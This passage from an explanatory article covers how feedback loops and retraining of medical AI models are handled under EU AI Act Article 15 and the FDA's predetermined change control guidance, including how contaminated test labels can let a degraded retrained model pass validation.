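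Diagnosis counts can also change because the definition of a disease changes, even if the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same encounters and found rates of 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9%. A hospital that switched definitions could more than double its recorded sepsis cases.

Only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after launch, according to a study by Dolin and colleagues cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models*. The FDA collects reports of adverse events, but Afdideh and colleagues note that a gradual decline in a model's performance doesn't count as an adverse event.

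### European rules on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must design these systems to remove or minimise the risk that biased outputs will shape the data the systems later take in. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

This clearly applies to a model that updates itself from each new patient. It is less clear whether this covers a locked model that the manufacturer replaces every year with a retrained version, although the same loop can occur there. The article also doesn't specify which measures are suitable, so a manufacturer could choose among those described here.

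The rule doesn't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because the European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements for AI in regulated products. Stand-alone high-risk systems in areas the Act lists separately must comply from 2 December 2027.

*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a plan to stop applying the Act's high-risk requirements directly to medical devices. The final compromise didn't adopt this plan, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The requirements generally cover AI devices that an outside body must assess, usually those in risk class IIa or higher.

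The amendment leaves two possible gaps. First, the European Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because other product laws give equal protection, and it may limit Article 15. Second, systems on the market before the 2028 date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A model that a manufacturer launches in 2027 and never changes could therefore stay outside the rule, though without retraining it couldn't learn from its own effects.

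The amended Act also lets developers and hospitals use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and they follow strict safeguards. For hospitals, the text mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. With such data, a hospital could more easily check whether a model misses a condition more often in one ethnic group, but the Act doesn't require this check.

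Retraining can also require a new assessment of the device. Under the EU AI Act, retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it in the original assessment (*One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, 2026). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed such a plan must be.

### American rules on planned changes

The FDA's system of pre-approved changes is more developed. The agency finalised its guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.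 Approval doesn't allow a model to learn freely or take on a new medical purpose.

The guidance, which isn't legally binding, recommends that manufacturers set pass marks in advance. If a retrained model fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the model. The guidance also recommends that manufacturers justify the labels they test against and keep test data separate from training data.

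These precautions could stop a model that had deteriorated, provided the test labels are correct. Keeping the test data separate prevents a model from memorising the answers, but an earlier version may still have influenced them. If doctors using the first version recorded meningitis as malaria, and some of those records ended up in the test set, a retrained model that repeated the mistake would pass.
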